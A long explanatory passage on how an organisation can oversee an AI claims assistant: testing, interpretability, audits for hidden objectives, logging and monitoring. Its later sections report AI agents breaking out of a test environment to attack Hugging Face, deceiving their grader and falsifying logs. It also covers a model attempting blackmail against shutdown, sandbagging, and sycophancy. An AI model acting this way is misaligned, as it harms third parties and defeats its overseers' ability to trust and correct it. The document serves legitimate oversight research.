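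Testers try to make tests resemble real use. OpenAI built some of its safety tests from real conversations, and it simulated GPT-6 Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Other testers rewrite the simulated surroundings and ask a model whether the new version looks less like a test than the original. Realistic tests may still not represent typical use. OpenAI chose many of the conversations because earlier models had handled them badly, and it warns that the error rates do not apply to average use.

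The model could detect the insurer's test claims from cruder signs, such as 300 customers called Max Mustermann all claiming exactly 1,000 euros. To avoid this, the insurer can use old claims with the personal details changed and send them through the same harness as live ones. It can also run a *shadow test*, in which the new assistant receives each incoming claim alongside the existing process but its decisions have no effect. Because the claims are real, there is little to show the model that it is being tested. But a shadow test covers only the claims that arrive while it runs, so one in June will include few burst pipes.

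### Conditions that nobody thought of

Test results support conclusions about the conditions sampled. After its 300 tests, the insurer could write, "Based on a random sample of last year's claims, we are 95% confident that the assistant, running the June model with revision 41 of the system prompt, decides fewer than 1% of such claims wrongly." Each part of that sentence limits the conclusion, and a change to the model or the prompt is a reason to repeat the tests.

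The insurer could not say that the assistant is 99% reliable in all its *operating conditions*, the range of inputs, users and surroundings for which it is meant to work. Last year's claims include none caused by a volcanic ash cloud and perhaps none with photographs of damage forged using an image generator. If nobody thought of forged photographs, they are also missing from the pairwise table, and running 1,024 tests instead of 16 would not add them.

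The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), part of a study of AI testing for the US Air Force, notes that data on rare events are hard to gather and that testers can only simulate events that have not yet happened. Simulations and expert advice help fill gaps in the data, but the gaps are hard to find, and systems can still behave unexpectedly when operating conditions change.

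The insurer can at least find more conditions to test by consulting claims handlers, who remember strange cases, and outsiders, who may ask about something that everyone at the insurer takes for granted. It can also restrict the assistant to conditions already tested, for instance by sending every claim in an untested language to a human.

### Whether the overseer should run tests herself

Specialists will usually design better tests than the overseer and can run far more of them. If she picks twenty claims to test herself, she may choose only those where she already expects failures, and one glaring mistake could make her distrust an assistant that is nearly always right. Twenty successes would prove little, since they are consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%.

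But she would probably learn things by testing the system herself that the specialists' report leaves out. A report might list a refused claim as one error among 300. If she tries the claim herself, she can add the missing invoice, then change the date, and find out what changes the assistant's decision. She also sees what a wrong decision looks like on her screen, where she will have to recognise one later. Faas and colleagues' experiment with graders did not test whether probing a system teaches overseers more than reading a report.

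Doing both takes little effort. The specialists can run the 300 tests, and the overseer can spend an afternoon on twenty of her own, drawn from her list of harms and including some she expects the assistant to handle well. She should treat each one as a prediction test and write down her expectation beforehand, because even a correct decision can surprise her.

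## Examining the model's internals

A model can pass every test an overseer thinks of if it recognises that it is being tested, or if training has taught it to hide a behaviour. *Interpretability* researchers instead study the internal numbers a neural network produces on its way to an answer, and try to work out what it is computing. At the invented insurer, the language model is the obvious candidate for this kind of study.

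### Activations, features and the tools for finding them

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer updates a long list of numbers, called the model's *activations*. The activations depend on the text, whereas the model's weights are set during training and stay the same for every text. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to get a score for each possible next token.

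A single number in an activation rarely means much, so researchers look for *features*, which are patterns across all the numbers that correspond to something recognisable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or the length of a line of text. They usually assume that each activation is a sum of a few features from a very large set.

A *probe* is a simple formula that detects one feature. To build one, a researcher might record the model's activations for a thousand claims on lapsed policies and a thousand on current ones, then fit a formula that distinguishes the two groups. Probes take little compute, but each one detects only the feature its builder chose to look for. A probe can also pick up information that is present in the model but that the model doesn't use, so detecting a lapsed policy doesn't show that the lapse affects the model's decision.

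A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few features at a time. Nobody has to choose the features in advance, so it may reveal some that no one expected. Training it takes a lot of computation, and people still have to work out what each feature means by examining the texts that activate it.

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how features in earlier layers contributed to features in later layers, and finally to the answer. According to *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, Anthropic's earlier *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced hidden multi-step reasoning and the planning of rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each graph covers a single input, so a graph of one refused flood claim could show what led to that refusal, but a second refusal would need a separate graph.

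### From a reading to a tested claim

A newer method, the *Jacobian lens*, turns an activation into a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues built it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) to find concepts that a model could put into words, even if it never does.

They first calculate how a small change to the activations h at layer ℓ and token t would change the activations of the final layer, at that token and at later ones t′. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts:

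J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The averaging separates what an activation generally disposes the model to say from its effect in one particular text. To read a new activation, they multiply it by J(ℓ), rescale it, and apply the fixed matrix W that the model itself uses after its last layer:

word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

Here, norm is the rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are the reading.

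In one example, the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks high in the readings from the middle layers. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then finds its number of legs.

The reading alone can't establish this, since "spider" might be a by-product that plays no part in the answer. Gurnee and colleagues therefore measure how much of the "spider" and "ant" patterns the activation contains, swap the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If the amounts were 9 for spider and 1 for ant, for example, the model would continue with 1 for spider and 9 for ant. When they made the actual swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

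They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also considered whether the "spider" pattern might contain some of the pattern for "8", so that the exchange changed the answer directly. If so, exchanging the animals and exchanging the numbers should take effect at the same layers, but exchanging the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier.

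In the failed trials, the original concept had often been only weakly present in the reading. The model may have represented it in a form that the lens doesn't capture, so a failed exchange does not show that the claim was wrong.

Someone with access to the insurer's language model could test its reasons for a refusal in this way. But if the suspected cause is in the input, such as the language of a letter written in Portuguese, translating the letter is easier and needs no access to the model. Interventions are more useful when the model has inferred the suspected cause, such as a customer's nationality, because nobody can edit an inference out of the letter.

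### What is fixed and what changes

Some of these findings concern the model's structure, so they add to static understanding. Gurnee and colleagues found that the part of an activation their lens can read accounts for at most 10% of the activation's variation and is mostly confined to the middle layers. In the first third of the model, the readings are largely noise, and in the last few layers they mostly show the next word.

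They then tested what the model uses the readable part for. They gave it passages in Spanish and swapped the pattern for Spanish with the one for French. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The same difference appeared across eight passages. The model seems to use the readable part for reporting and reasoning, but not for more automatic work.

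This limits what an overseer could conclude when the lens shows nothing wrong. If the claims assistant has learned to distrust handwritten letters automatically, the lens may show nothing about handwriting. The lens also works better for some concepts than for others. In another set of exchanges, 42 of 48 succeeded with countries and none of 48 with number words, although some worked when the researchers doubled the strength of the intervention.

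Other findings come from readings taken while the model runs. In one example, a user mentions taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a normal dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous one, and adds that the pain is gone. Before the model reaches the end of the message, the reading contains "safe" for the first dose and "dangerous" for the second. Before the model was trained as an assistant, its readings contained "pain" and "now" for both doses.

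Researchers can also suppress the patterns they find inside a model. In a simulated office, Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed patterns such as "fake" and "fictional", which showed that the model recognised the situation as artificial, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. A developer could use this intervention to check whether a model's good behaviour in a test depends on recognising the test. In this case, most of the good behaviour did not depend on it, since the model still refrained from blackmail in 93% of runs.

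A third use is to compare *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Gurnee and colleagues examined four checkpoints of a model that other researchers had deliberately taught to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, they counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the readings at the start of the answer:

| Checkpoint | Deception-related words in the readings |
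|---|---|
| Before any of this training | Almost none |
| After training on documents that describe ways to cheat | Many |
| After practice on programming tasks, where the model learned to cheat | More |
| After safety training | Fewer, but still present |

After the safety training, the model behaved well in ordinary conversation but still misbehaved on longer coding tasks, so the remaining words were a useful warning. The second row is harder to interpret because the model had just been trained on documents about cheating, and the words could reflect that subject as much as a tendency to cheat. A developer could still respond to such a rise by testing the model before continuing, but the insurer can't, because it receives only the finished model.

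### Audits of models with planted secrets

None of this shows whether people can find a problem in a model without already knowing what it is. Researchers test this with *auditing games*, in which one group plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic worked with a model that had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. For example, one supposed bias favoured recipes with chocolate, so the model tended to add chocolate to banana bread. The auditing teams had either *black-box* access, which let them only send inputs and read outputs, or *white-box* access, which also let them examine the internals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three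 of the four teams found the objective. One technique from the 2025 study was to have the model write the user's next message, because a model may reveal there what it has learned to hide in its own answers.

Developers can use the study's method to test their auditors by planting a fault and checking whether the auditors find it. But human teams are scarce, and they cannot repeat a game once they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, replaced them with an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. The agent solved the same game in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. A single run that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model has no hidden objective. At a 13% success rate, even ten independent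 runs would all miss the objective about a quarter of the time (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25).

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the game to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used two methods to teach the behaviours and two to train the models not to confess. Their investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. These are some of the results:

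| What the agent had | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper model that writes many opening texts for the audited model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a helper model that sets up many conversations in which the audited model writes the user's part | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a method that pushes the activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

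The honesty method did worse than chat alone because it made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Other white-box tools helped in some cases. On one version of a model whose hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. It found the behaviour in 15 attempts when a helper model wrote the first words of the model's answer, a method that needs no access to the internals.

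White-box tools improved the agent's results mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than without them. This is discouraging because overseers would most want to look inside models that conceal their behaviour well.

The agent also failed to use good evidence. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers that the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for the specific trick. A more capable agent or an experienced researcher might have done better. All 56 models in the main experiment also derive from one base model, and their narrow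 training may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops by itself.

In another game, the auditors had to tell which of five models were *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, report that the auditors classified one of the five correctly, and two once they could also train the models. Probes showed promise, but the auditors could not trust the results because they had trouble interpreting, calibrating and validating the probes. Further training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden ability in every sandbagging model, but a harmless model could also improve greatly after training. A developer could use such training to check what a model can do before relying on a low score for a dangerous skill.

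The best result is on an easier problem, detecting saboteurs that were not trained to conceal themselves. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated agent apply Anthropic's own pre-release audit to five models. The auditors identified all three that had been trained to sabotage the company and raised no alarm about the two harmless ones. This gives a customer some reassurance about open sabotage, but not about sabotage that a model hides.

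Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to the model from the 2025 game. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 readings at the start of its answers, even when the question was an unrelated sum. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. But the researchers already knew the objective when they chose to count these two words. An auditor who didn't know it would have seen them in a list with "assistant", "chat" and "bot", and might have overlooked them. A blind test would show how often auditors notice them.

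### How much to expect of interpretability

Researchers disagree about where this work is heading. Gurnee and colleagues, who are among the more hopeful, think their lens could be highly useful for monitoring and that further work could let people rely on it more. But they do not claim that monitoring the readable part of the activations is sufficient, or that any sophisticated plan would have to appear there.

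Others doubt that anyone will ever fully explain how a large model works. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda for the *80,000 Hours* podcast in September 2025, writes that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. The experiments so far are consistent with this. Gurnee and colleagues can't interpret some of their readings, and they don't know what causes a concept to enter the readable part. But their exchanges show that a partial explanation is sometimes enough to predict the effect of an intervention.

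Nanda's own response is to judge methods by their results on practical tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes their team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team proposes starting with simple methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the chain of thought, and designing new ones only when those fail. Members of the team, including János Kramár, had earlier reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and made research on these a lower priority.

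*AuditBench* supports judging methods this way. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools whose output did well when assessed on its own often failed to help the agent reach the right answer. A developer who checked only whether the output looked informative would have overrated several of these tools.

Critics of the pragmatic approach fear that it will crowd out understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who pursue both understanding and better scores will end up putting the scores first. One reader, replying to Nanda and colleagues, points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be useful. That is a good reason to fund basic research, but an overseer has to decide what to rely on this year, and practical results matter more for that decision.

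Researchers also often have no independent way to check a reading. Some newer tools describe an activation in full sentences, and *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that these descriptions can include thoughts the model never had. In one conversation, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model replied in Russian. According to one such tool, the model had represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The Jacobian lens showed nothing Russian at those early points. Gurnee and colleagues scored the lens as wrong because their benchmark treated the other tool's findings as correct, but they acknowledge that this tool may be unreliable.

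Present evidence gives overseers good reason to investigate a suspicious reading of a model's internals, preferably with an intervention or a test of the model's behaviour, but much less reason to treat a clean reading as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### Who can look inside, and what others should ask

These methods require access to the model's activations, so overseers have to run the model on hardware they control or have the developer do it. The insurer buys its language model as a service, so it has neither the weights nor the activations. Some black-box techniques may also be unavailable to it, because they require control over the exact format of the text the model receives.

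An organisation that runs an open-weight model has more options. The Jacobian lens needs one matrix per layer, computed once per model, and one multiplication per layer for each reading. Anyone can browse readings from some open models on the website Neuronpedia. Interpreting the readings takes more skill, and few people have it. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of some white-box tools in several stages before their agent could use it.

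A word such as "fake" or "fraud" in the readings might be a warning in a coding assistant, but it is to be expected when an insurance claims assistant reads a forged invoice. Overseers would have to learn what normal readings look like for claims before treating any of them as an alarm.

The insurer's overseer can leave the technical work to the supplier and ask about its results:

- Which version of the model did you examine?
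- Which hidden behaviours did you look for, and what did you find?
- Have your auditors been tested on models with planted faults that were trained to conceal them? How many did they find, and how often did they accuse a harmless model?
- For each important claim about what the model computes, did you intervene to test it, and how often did the intervention have the expected effect?
- Do you take readings while customers use the model? If so, who sees the warnings, and will you tell us about them?

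If the supplier offers such warnings, the rate of false alarms matters a great deal. Suppose its probe catches 90% of the claims in which the model conceals something, and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If the model conceals something in one claim in a thousand, an overseer with 500 claims a day can expect about ten false alarms daily and one real warning about every two days. Checking them all, at four minutes each, would take about 40 minutes of her day. That might be worthwhile, but she can only decide if the supplier gives her both rates and says what kind of text it measured them on.

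## Observing the system in operation

Once the claims assistant is in use, the overseer can learn from how it handles real claims. Some conditions are so rare that testing will probably miss them. If one claim in 10,000 involves a customer who holds two policies on the same house, a random sample of 300 test claims has about a 3% chance of including such a case. At 500 claims a day, one arrives about every twenty days.

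People also respond to a system in ways that its tests don't cover. Suppose a garage notices that the insurer pays invoices below 2,000 euros within minutes, and starts charging 1,900 euros for repairs that used to cost 1,500. Every component still works as specified. The insurer's test claims could not have shown this price increase, because they date from before the assistant existed, when the garage had no reason to charge more.

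A drawback of learning this way is that the mistakes affect real customers. Causes are also harder to separate than in a test, because the weather, the customers and the software may all have changed in the same week. To explain something odd, the overseer may have to go back to testing on the copy of the system.

### What to record

A *log* records events, such as when the payment rule held a payment. The trace of a claim also contains the text that passed between components. To investigate a wrong decision weeks later, the overseer needs to know what each component received and produced. If the log contains only the refusal, she can't tell whether the language model misread the policy or the search index sent it the wrong policy.

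For every claim, the insurer could log:

- the time of each step;
- the version of each component, including the system prompt and the harness, and the date of the search index;
- the classifier's label and the policy passages that the index returned;
- the draft decision, and each call to the payment tool with its result;
- what the overseer did, including how long she had the claim open and what she changed.

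The insurer can use the last item to check the oversight itself. If she releases held payments after eight seconds on average, she is not reading them.

Full traces also contain the customer's letters and photographs, and perhaps medical records for a travel claim. Keeping all of them for years would be costly and intrusive. But a customer may take two months to complain about a refusal, so deleting traces after four weeks would be too soon. One compromise is to keep every full trace for three months, and after that only the traces of complaints, reversed decisions and claims that set off an alert, plus a random sample so that investigators can later see what ordinary claims looked like.

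### Logging and monitoring under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the monitoring of high-risk systems between the supplier and the organisation that uses the system. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify when a system may present a risk or when someone has substantially modified it, and must support monitoring by both parties.

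Article 26 requires the user organisation to monitor the system according to the instructions for use. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents.

Under Article 72, the supplier must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, following a written plan. Where relevant, the analysis must include interactions with other AI systems. The 2026 amendment postponed the duties in Articles 12 and 26, and those on documentation, to December 2027 at the earliest.

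These articles leave many decisions about logging and review to the organisation. For most systems, Article 12 doesn't list the events to record, and none of the three articles sets a share of outputs that a person must review. An insurer could store six months of logs without anyone reading them.

### How long a fault stays hidden

Suppose a fault spoils 1% of claims, or about five a day. The overseer reviews a random 50 of the day's 500 claims, which takes her 200 minutes, and she recognises 60% of the faulty claims she sees. Each review then has a 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 chance of revealing the fault. The chance that at least one of the 50 reviews does so is

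1 − (1 − 0.006)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26

or about 26% a day. If this chance is the same every day, the expected wait is 1/0.26 ≈ 3.8 days, during which about 19 claims go wrong. She could also be unlucky. There is a 5% chance that she will have found nothing after ten days and 50 faulty claims.

Even this is optimistic, because she may correct the first faulty claim as a one-off. She finds 50 × 0.006 = 0.3 faulty claims a day on average, so if she needs to see three before she suspects a common cause, the expected wait is ten days.

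Manheim and Homewood's metric, which multiplies coverage, detection and remediation, measures something else about the same case. The overseer covers 10% of claims and recognises 60% of the faulty ones among them. If she manages to correct 90% of the errors she recognises, the result is

10% × 60% × 90% = 5.4%

Out of 1,000 faulty claims, she sees 100, recognises 60 as faulty and corrects 54, or 5.4%. Correcting all 60 would raise this only to 6%, because she never opens the other 900.

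Once she knows that the fault occurs whenever the index returns an expired policy, someone can search good logs for every claim in which that happened, including those she never opened. This raises coverage of that one fault from 10% to nearly 100%. Her daily sample is much more useful for discovering a fault than for repairing its effects one claim at a time.

### Random and risk-based samples

If the overseer has a suspicion, she can find a fault faster by looking where she expects it. Suppose it is July, when 100 of the 500 daily claims concern travel, and she suspects the travel claims. The fault spoils five claims a day as before. Her chance of finding it on a given day depends on how she picks her 50 claims and on whether she is right:

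| Her 50 claims | The fault affects only travel claims | The fault affects only other claims |
|---|---|---|
| All random | 26% | 26% |
| All travel | 78% | 0% |
| 25 travel, 25 random | 60% | 14% |

The mixed sample is a sensible default. It is more than twice as fast as a random one when her suspicion is right, and it still gives her some chance of success when she is wrong. She should note which claims came from the random half, because only those give her a fair estimate of the assistant's overall error rate.

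Choosing by suspicion has another problem, which grows over time. If she picks claims according to where she has found errors before, the record of past errors increasingly reflects where she looked. Manheim and Homewood note that feedback sometimes masks errors in this way. They cite *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), in which Ensign and colleagues use a simple model to explain the effect in software that decides where to send police patrols.

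A city has two districts, and each day the police patrol one of them. They choose by drawing a ball from an urn that holds red balls for one district and black balls for the other, and then put the ball back. If the officers find a crime on patrol, they add a ball of that district's colour. They learn nothing about the district they did not visit.

Suppose both districts have the same crime rate, but the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones, perhaps because of old arrest records. On average, the red district gets 60% of the patrols, so it supplies 60% of the discovered crimes and 60% of the new balls. The expected share of red balls therefore stays at 60%, however long the process runs. Anyone looking at the discovered crimes would think they confirmed the original belief. If one district has slightly more crime, the result is worse, because that district ends up with almost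 all the patrols.

Ensign and colleagues find that crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it. They propose giving a crime that police discover less weight the more likely police were to be in that district. Their urn model simplifies real policing, but it shows that more data will not correct an error when the error determines which data people collect.

The insurer's overseer can apply the same remedy by dividing the number of errors she found in each type of claim by the number of claims of that type she reviewed. Suppose 600 of her last 1,000 reviews were of travel claims, and 12 of the 20 errors she found were in those reviews. The error rate is 2% for both travel claims (12/600) and other claims (8/400), so she found more errors in travel claims only because she reviewed more of them. She can only do this calculation if the log records the reviews that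 found no error as well as those that did.

### Displays that help the reviewer

Overseers cannot see some faults on a screen that shows one claim at a time. Gaube and colleagues point out that signs of trouble may appear only in aggregate or be spread across several components. The two storm payments of 1,500 euros each look normal in a list of payments, but a list of totals per claim would show a settlement of 3,000 euros that nobody had read.

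In the grading workshops by Faas and colleagues, all four groups designed screens that sorted or grouped the student answers. Two groups left out a button to accept or reject each grade, because it would tempt the overseer to regrade everything. Several participants wanted to see the AI's confidence, and one would have started with the answers the AI was least confident about. Nobody tested these paper designs. Starting with the least confident answers would not help an overseer find errors caused by a stale search index, since a language model can be very confident about last year's policy.

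Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) later tried such ideas on a real job in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. They followed eight tutors of a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant helped the course's 159 students with exercises. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and handed out four questionnaires.

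By the first workshop, tutors were calling the work boring and tedious. They couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything, and they didn't agree on how the assistant ought to behave. In week 9, the researchers made six changes:

- a filter for choosing conversations, for example by length;
- a way to save a conversation for later;
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors;
- an inbox with comments on the tutors' own feedback;
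- a way to send a message to the student;
- a one-off revision of the assistant's system prompt, based on the tutors' feedback so far.

The filter and the sharing page were the most successful. Seven of the eight tutors valued the filter, and seven rated their sense of mastery higher after the changes. Yet in the second workshop, all eight were still unsure how much their feedback mattered. One tutor had noticed treating something as a problem in one conversation and taking the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can settle this, because someone in the organisation has to decide what the assistant should do.

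The study is small, and the tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface. It measured how they experienced the work but not how many errors they caught, and the two can conflict. The tutors used the filter to pick the conversations they found most stimulating, which probably kept them attentive but made their sample less representative. The insurer could assign half the overseer's claims at random and let her choose the rest. It could also tell her what happened after each correction, since the tutors most missed having that information.

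### Alerts and routine review

Gaube and colleagues note that people are bad at watching a screen for hours when almost nothing happens. An alert spares the overseer some of this watching by notifying her when a measure passes a set limit. If the insurer sets an alert for when the newest document in the search index is more than 48 hours old, she will learn that the index is stale without reviewing any claims. But somebody has to think of a failure before they can write an alert for it, so she should continue her random reviews even when no alert has gone off.

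An organisation also needs to assign someone to respond to alerts and agree in advance what the response will be. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an OpenAI team had seen in late May that models were reaching the open internet from their test environment, and the evaluation continued after the June alert.

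OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models were operating under reduced safeguards during these tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards in the company's public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. An organisation may therefore have good monitoring tools but not use them where it takes the greatest risks.

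### What the records showed afterwards

OpenAI let outsiders examine the records of the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied mainly on the contents of a message board that the agents had set up without permission and on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain of thought. They concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July.

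OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. The records showed that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Many agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for a way to deceive the program that would score them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this program worked, and less to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

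Which records the investigators received affected what they understood. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. They then substantially expanded and revised their report. To check how complete the new set was, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. They estimated that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

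The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. An organisation that wants to trust its logs should store them where the system it is monitoring can't alter them.

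Many of the transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators handed most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the AI services for this, worth about 400,000 dollars, for free. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model, and METR could not rule out that the agents doing its analysis were misleading it.

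METR did not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, because these questions were outside the agreed scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that no unmarked removal affected its conclusions.

### The chain of thought as evidence

The investigators could describe the agents' motives in detail because they had the agents' chains of thought. Someone who saw only the actions might easily have taken the attack for an attempt to steal answers. The agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, even though anyone with the full transcript could read both. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?"

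METR suggests that the agents may have been so unguarded because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and act on them anyway. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call monitoring chains of thought a new and fragile opportunity for safety, and urge developers to consider how their training decisions affect it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, so an overseer can't assume that a newer model's reasoning will reveal as much as an older one's.

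A chain of thought can also be misleading without being deceptive. The claims assistant may write that it is refusing a claim because the repair invoice is missing, when the real cause is something else in the letter. The overseer can check this by adding the invoice and rerunning the claim on the copy of the system.

She can do this only if she can see the reasoning. Some suppliers provide only a summary of the chain of thought, or nothing, and a summary may leave out the sentence that mattered. The insurer should ask about this before it signs the contract, and again whenever the supplier releases a new model.

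## Keeping the understanding current as the system changes

An overseer is more likely to hear about a new model from the supplier than about any other change. Many other changes have no name or release date, but any of them can mean that something she has learned about the claims assistant is no longer true.

### Six kinds of change

| Change | Example at the invented insurer | Who knows first | How the overseer can learn of it |
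|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces the June release with an October one | The supplier | Notice required by contract; the version number in each log entry |
| Changed prompt or setting | The claims department edits the system prompt | Whoever makes the edit | A shared change log; a comparison with the last saved copy |
| Changed infrastructure | The supplier moves the model to different chips | The supplier's engineers, who may not realise that it affects the answers | The same test claims, run every week |
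| Accumulated memory | The assistant keeps notes on each garage and uses them in later claims | Often nobody | The same claim, run with the notes and without them |
| Drift in inputs | More customers send photographs and fewer send typed invoices | Staff who handle incoming claims | Drift measures; samples checked by hand |
| Changed habits of users | Customers have chatbots write their letters | The customers, then the handlers who talk to them | Conversations with handlers; whole claims read from start to finish |

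Memory is a difficult case because it can change the assistant's behaviour without anyone deciding to change anything. The assistant might note in March that a garage charged too much, and by September it might be asking that garage's customers for extra documents, even though the model, the prompt and the code haven't changed.

The person who learns of a change may not be the one who needs to know about it. In the hospital that Gaube and colleagues describe, clinical safety officers monitor drift in the AI tool, while a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. If the officers see that the tool has become worse on scans from a new machine, the radiologist needs to know before the next audit.

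### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, excessively agreeable. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed tests, including those of behaviour. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version. But the safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and no test before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

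OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model too agreeable. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also used such ratings, so it was a poor way to detect this problem.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who tested ChatGPT on Monday morning could have been studying a combination of model and prompt that was no longer in use by Wednesday.

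OpenAI did not announce the update to customers in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional trial phase for some updates, and said it would block a launch over bad behaviour even when the only evidence is testers' judgement.

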